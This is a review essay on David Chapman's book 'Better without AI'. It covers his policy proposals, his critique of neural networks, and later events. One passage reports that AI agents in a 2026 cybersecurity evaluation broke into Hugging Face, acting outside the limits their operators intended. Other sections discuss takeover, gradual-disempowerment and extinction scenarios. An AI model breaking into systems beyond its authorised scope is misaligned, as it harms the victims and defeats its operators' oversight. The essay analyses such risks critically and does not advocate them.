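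The models are old by now, and the newest dates from spring 2025. If the trend with size continued, a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3 points. Better training for persuasion could add more, and a company that can sell the result to advertisers or campaigns has a reason to pay for that training.

### Agents are no longer hypothetical

Chapman thinks talk of mind-like AI, imagined as a person-like agent with its own goals, distracts people from likelier dangers. When he wrote, he could contrast such agents with the technology people were using, but that contrast has largely disappeared. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August.

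The break-in counts against the claim about distraction. The present-day AI that Chapman wants people to watch now includes software that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other people's computers. Anyone who had thought only about feeds for the previous three years would have been badly prepared for it, and people who had worried about goal-directed AI would have been better prepared, even if they expected something more dramatic.

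Chapman's view that minds don't matter holds up better. The incident involved access to insecure computers, which is the power he singled out. A group of programs attacking a website during a test is also a reasonable example of the inhuman agency he warned about.

One break-in can't show which danger is more likely. A break-in is a single event with a victim who notices it, while a political party decays slowly, with no date and no obvious victim. A count of incidents will therefore make agents look worse than feeds even if they aren't. The break-in is also weak evidence for a fast takeoff, since human criminals break into computers too and none of the three leaps had to happen first. It does make one assumption of the extinction story more credible, that capable systems may act well outside the limits their operators intended.

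### Losing control slowly

Chapman was early in describing a loss of control without a sudden takeover. The theory of gradual disempowerment, published in 2025, describes a different version, in which people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, because institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Like Chapman's scenarios, this doesn't require anyone to intend harm. But in his scenarios institutions stop working, while under gradual disempowerment they may work very efficiently for something other than human beings. His disasters also leave survivors who can rebuild, whereas gradual disempowerment would be global and permanent and could end in extinction.

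The theory's proponents say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, which supports Chapman's suspicion that alignment research misses part of the problem. But they also say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Chapman set extinction by superintelligence aside partly because nobody knows how to prevent it, and if slow disasters are just as hard to prevent, that is no longer a reason to focus on them instead.

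A story on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further than Chapman in separating power from intelligence. Its AI is less capable than human experts, but people give it power anyway because of hype and greed. A company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot that produces cheap, badly planned flats. Other firms copy Vastum, and politicians and AI companies discredit the experts who object. Air traffic control and the electricity supply begin to fail. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

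The story ends with the machine being connected to the weapons, a clear last step that Chapman's war scenario lacks. Its author calls it very unlikely, but says it has some advantages over the typical doomsday story. It assumes that AI stays mediocre, which has already aged badly. Chapman's scenario doesn't need that assumption, because a better text generator would only make the propaganda more effective.

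By 2026, writers on AI risk were also paying more attention to the middle ground that Chapman had called neglected. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) reviews a range of bad outcomes, with special weight on concentrated power. Its author rejects a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group, even if everyone is materially well off. This is close to Chapman's definition of Scary AI, which also covers power in human hands. But the author fears that some remedies, such as limiting advanced AI to a chosen few, would concentrate power too. The author wants narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

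## What does Chapman want done instead, and would it work?

Most of Chapman's own proposals are equally narrow. The book's chapter of practical advice lists seven actions. According to Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), they are meant for the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments. A reader who listed the actions under chavenet's post left out "Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!!".

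| Action | Who would mainly have to act | What it would cut off |
|---|---|---|
| End digital surveillance | Governments, and individuals who block trackers | The personal data that recommenders learn from |
| Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity | Software companies, and the governments that regulate them | Easy access to other people's computers |
| Mistrust machine learning | Computer professionals, buyers and regulators | Reliance on error-prone systems for decisions that matter |
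| Fight "DOOM AI" with science and engineering | Researchers and their funders | The use of systems that nobody understands |
| Spurn artificial ideology | Anyone who uses a feed, and employers | The supply of people who spread hostile posts |
| Recognise that AI is probably net harmful | The public, AI organisations and governments | Political support for building more of it |
| Create a negative public image for AI | Campaigners and the public | Advertising companies' motive for funding research |

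### Data, security and politics at work

Chapman thinks eliminating databases of personal information would reduce several major risks at once. People can act alone by installing an ad blocker, which the FBI recommends as protection against cybercriminals, or together by campaigning for privacy laws. Fluidity's notes on the chapter link to a lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Kochava of selling data that tracks people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship. The digital rights group EFF wants a law that covers all corporate surveillance and closes the loophole that lets governments get personal data from brokers.

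These measures would hurt targeted advertising more than they would hurt the feeds. A platform can learn what holds its users' attention from their activity on the platform itself, which a tracker blocker doesn't hide. To break the engagement loop, a privacy law would have to limit how a company uses its own records, which is a much bigger demand. Ending surveillance also wouldn't do much about persuasive chatbots, since personal information made them only slightly more persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

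Cybersecurity is the easiest of the seven actions to defend, because it helps against criminals, hostile states and runaway software alike. Chapman blames weak incentives for insecure systems, and some politicians agree. Friedman (2025), in *House Homeland Chairman Green considers options for encouraging secure by design products*, quotes the Republican congressman Mark Green, who once ran a healthcare company, as saying that "first to market results in rushed applications with vulnerabilities". EFF points out that there are long-standing security practices, though AI break-ins may feel like a new problem. If companies know what to do and don't do it, Chapman is right to ask for a mandate as well as more research. Replacing old software would be the slow part, since hospitals and power companies keep some programs for decades.

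Chapman's advice to spurn artificial ideology seems to depend on private willpower, and one person who ignores a feed changes very little. The notes to that chapter include a more promising idea, from the post "Coinbase Is A Mission Focused Company", in which the cryptocurrency exchange asked its staff to keep unrelated political causes out of work. If feeds damage organisations by setting colleagues against each other, an employer can use such a rule to protect the organisation even if every employee still reads an angry feed at home. However, the rule can also silence complaints that deserve a hearing.

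### Would bad publicity work?

Chapman wants to give AI a bad name because he thinks advertising companies fund research partly to look good. When he wrote, these companies were a main source of research funding. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech’s control* reports that advertising brought in over $140 billion for Google and $84 billion for Facebook in one year, and that both invested heavily in AI. But these figures don't show that they invested to look good.

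Americans have since come to distrust AI, though the book had little to do with it. According to Fortune (2025), 39% of people polled in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% in China. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited these figures as proof that donors who fear AI had paid for a propaganda campaign, but the figures don't show why the two countries differ. The journalist Nilay Patel, quoted in Willison (2026), said in November 2026 that the industry would not recover until its products made people's lives better without an advertising campaign to convince them of it.

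Yet people kept using the products. Willison (2025) quotes another critic of the industry, Anil Dash, who agreed with nearly all the common criticisms of AI but thought that competing to make them sound more scathing had "done zero to slow down adoption". He acknowledged that companies inflate adoption by bundling AI with other software, but AI apps were also near the top of the app stores because individuals chose to download them.

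Public anger has had more effect where angry people can refuse something. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reports that communities have fought data centres hard enough to shake up the midterm elections, and that some newsroom employees have forced executives to withdraw rules requiring AI use. Neither case depended on embarrassing a company into spending less on research. Chapman was right that AI's image matters, but it seems to matter through its effect on voters and employees.

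Giving AI a bad name would also discredit things Chapman wants to keep. He thinks narrow AI for technical tasks is useful and probably safe, but a campaign against "AI" is unlikely to spare a program that reads X-rays. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier lists many of the harms critics complain about, from disinformation to the industry's energy use, but still wants researchers to have something to aim for. If AI becomes disreputable and only the people who worry about harm leave the field, its research will get worse.

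### AI as a hazardous product

One LessWrong reviewer particularly liked how Chapman treats AI risk as a consumer protection problem. As the reviewer describes it, Chapman would tighten the rules on data collection and treat machine-generated content as a hazard that deserves legal and social penalties, like carcinogens or the products of slave labour. The reviewer thought other people had overlooked this approach. It deals with harm that is happening now, it has succeeded in the past, and lawyers and campaigners can work on it without skill in alignment theory.

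Other commenters in the thread doubted that anyone could restrain AI. One thought a global ban on strong AI would gain momentum only after a huge but survivable disaster. Another replied that the problem was collective action, because each developer has good reason to race if AI is going to have massive effects, whatever ordinary people think.

An example with invented numbers shows when this worry is justified. Two companies each choose between a calm feed and an engaging one. If both choose calm, each earns 10. If only one switches to engaging, it earns 13 and its rival earns 6. If both switch, each earns 8. A company gains by switching whatever its rival does, so both end up with 8 although both would prefer 10. If a regulator fines each engaging feed 4, a company that switches alone earns 9 instead of 10, and one that switches when its rival has also switched earns 4 instead of 6. Both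 companies then do best by staying calm, and each earns 10 instead of the 8 it earned without the fine.

So a law can work where competition defeats voluntary restraint, provided someone can fine those who break it. A government can penalise any company that sells to its citizens, even a foreign one, so it can regulate feeds and chatbots without waiting for the rest of the world. It can't fine another government that builds AI for its army. For that case, a third commenter suggested treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, but feared that someone would invent a technology that got around the terms. Consumer protection is therefore much better suited to the harms in "Apocalypse now" than to a race to superintelligence.

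The comparison with carcinogens is also flawed, because a carcinogen harms the person who uses the product, while the damage Chapman fears from feeds falls on parties, newspapers and people who may never open the app. Slave labour is the better comparison, since its victims are not the buyers either. But a regulator can show that a factory uses forced labour, whereas nobody can yet show that a feed has wrecked an institution. It would be easier to start from the finding that users did not prefer the political tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for them, because that is closer to an ordinary complaint about a defective product.

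### "Gradient Dissent"

In his technical companion, "Gradient Dissent", Chapman argues for replacing neural networks altogether. The title is a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training them. In this method, a program measures the error in the network's answer, works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to it (a step called backpropagation, or backprop), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of adjustments, the network may perform very well, although nobody has specified how it should do so.

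Chapman thinks such systems are "unfixably unreliable", deceptive, expensive and inherently limited. Arnold summarizes him as saying that researchers get results by varying the mechanism and seeing what happens, with no theory to guide them. Chapman calls the misleading language that excuses this "backpropaganda". He grants that the best research on neural networks is excellent science, but says it mostly treats the network as a black box and studies how training goes, which tells users and the public little of what they need to know.

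Arnold and Chapman (2024) say in *Do AI As Science And Engineering Instead* that safety depends most on understanding that is "run-time, task-relevant, and algorithmic". For a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, run-time understanding concerns what the finished network does with a new X-ray, not how it learned. The understanding is task-relevant if it refers to things that matter for the diagnosis, such as shadows on the lungs, and algorithmic if it gives the steps from the image to the answer. Someone with this understanding could discover, for example, that the network was using a hospital's label in the corner of the image, which a high test score wouldn't reveal.

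Chapman's evidence that such understanding is possible comes from image classifiers, networks that name what a picture contains. He argues that their power comes from checking for an enormous number of simple, shallow patterns in parallel. His reading list includes a 2015 blog post about a leopard-print sofa that classifiers took for a big cat, and *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). The model in that paper looks at small patches of a photograph and ignores how they fit together, yet it does well on a standard test.

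The same list contains evidence that the fault may be fixable. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers relied more on texture than shape, but that training them to rely on shape made them more accurate and robust. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) built a much larger vision network and found that it balanced shape and texture more like a human than earlier models did.

Chapman thinks "quite different methods" could plausibly remedy the defects of text generators (Fluidity, *Better Text Generation With Science And Engineering*, 2025). Much of the research he lists there concerns retrieval, in which a program looks up passages in a database as it writes instead of relying entirely on its weights. A smaller network could then handle the language while the database supplied the facts, and people could correct mistakes by editing the database. Chapman asks whether better text generators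 would be good or bad, a reasonable question because a cheap, reliable one would also be better at producing the propaganda in his war scenario.

The reading list includes an old paper on common sense by the AI pioneer John McCarthy and a 1986 book about a parallel computer, but most of the rest is recent, and the retrieval systems on it use neural networks themselves. It doesn't support the commenter who thought Chapman bore a grudge on behalf of "whatever late 80s tech he worked with". The commenter has a better case in mocking Chapman for ascribing "deceptive cunning" to the mathematics behind image recognition, an odd phrase from someone who devotes a chapter to misleading talk about neural networks.

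Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Chapman lists, raises a more serious objection. Sutton argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that researchers designed around their own understanding of a task. Events since 2023 have favoured his argument. The strongest AI systems are still neural networks, and some of what they can now do is hard to reconcile with the phrase "inherently limited". In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, a question about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The mathematician Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, called the solution "from The Book", mathematicians' highest praise for an elegant proof.

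Researchers have also begun to develop the understanding Chapman asked for, without replacing the technology. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and many of them matched a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. This still falls short of what Chapman wants, because a list of what each part does doesn't yet explain how the parts work together to produce an answer. Neither the list nor such an explanation would make the answer correct.

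Unreliability matters less than Chapman suggests when errors are easy to catch. Suppose a system solves a problem correctly one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. A single answer will usually be wrong, but a user with a perfect checker can let the system try 20 times, which gives a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of at least one correct answer. Computers can check mathematical proofs this way. Nobody has a comparable checker for a government's foreign policy or a newspaper's account of an election, so "mistrust machine learning" remains good advice for the institutions Chapman worries about most.

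### Does science need powerful AI?

Faster medical progress is a common altruistic reason for building stronger AI, so Chapman has to explain how else people could achieve it. He suggests that powerful AI may be unnecessary for this, "or even irrelevant". Arguments that superintelligence will transform technology assume that a shortage of intelligence is the main limit on science, which he doubts. Progress requires experiments, and he thinks the proposals for using AI to speed them up through automation are mistaken.

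Chapman puts his hopes in people and institutions. He says "We already know how to dramatically accelerate science", and that the way to do it is "by getting out of the way". He also wants to find out what exceptional scientists do differently and whether others can learn it. And he thinks breakthroughs depend on unusual groups with the right habits of working together, which he calls "scenius", a borrowed word for communal genius.

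AI is clearly relevant in mathematics, which counts against this view. GPT-5.4 Pro solved an Erdős problem without any prior reform of mathematics departments, and an expert admired the proof for its elegance, which is hard to attribute to brute computing power.

Chapman's argument about experiments applies least to mathematics, however, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. By contrast, the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but still had to give it to patients and wait to see how their lungs responded.

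Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. A reform that halves the length of trials cuts it to 8. With both, the drug takes 4.4 years. On these numbers, Chapman is right that reform matters at least as much as AI, but wrong if he means AI is irrelevant. The calculation also leaves out the failure rate. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so AI that picked better candidates would help even if trials took just as long.

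In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position close to this one. They argue that AI's effects on society will unfold over decades, however fast its abilities improve, because people and organisations change slowly. But they expect AI to be transformative eventually and want society to benefit from it, whereas Chapman offers institutional reform as a way to do without it.

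That makes the trade he proposes harder to accept. In 2023 he could say that people would probably lose little by giving up advanced AI. But the solution to the Erdős problem came from the kind of powerful, general system he wants to avoid, so we can now see something we would lose. Reform would be difficult too, because if recommender systems are making institutions incapable of acting, as Chapman believes, universities and funding agencies will struggle to reform themselves.

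### Chapman's later statements

Chapman has promised to reverse his position if someone finds a beneficial path for AI. His public writing up to late 2025 gives no sign that he has. In March 2024 he advertised new material on AI in *News and Notes* under the title "How not to predict the future of AI", but most of his newsletters since then have been about other subjects. In 2025 he wrote a series on nobility, by which he means the wise and just use of power. In September 2025 the front page of his site *Meaningness* still listed *Better without AI*, with the promise to explain "how to avert a moderate apocalypse".

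Chapman does use AI tools. In notes from November 2025 in *Meaningness Podcast*, he says he used "AI" (his quotation marks) to remove pauses from a recorded conversation and make the speakers appear to look at the camera. He found the result uncanny and apologised for it. He also published an automatic transcript so that people could find the conversation through web searches, but advised them not to read it because it was "actively misleading in places".
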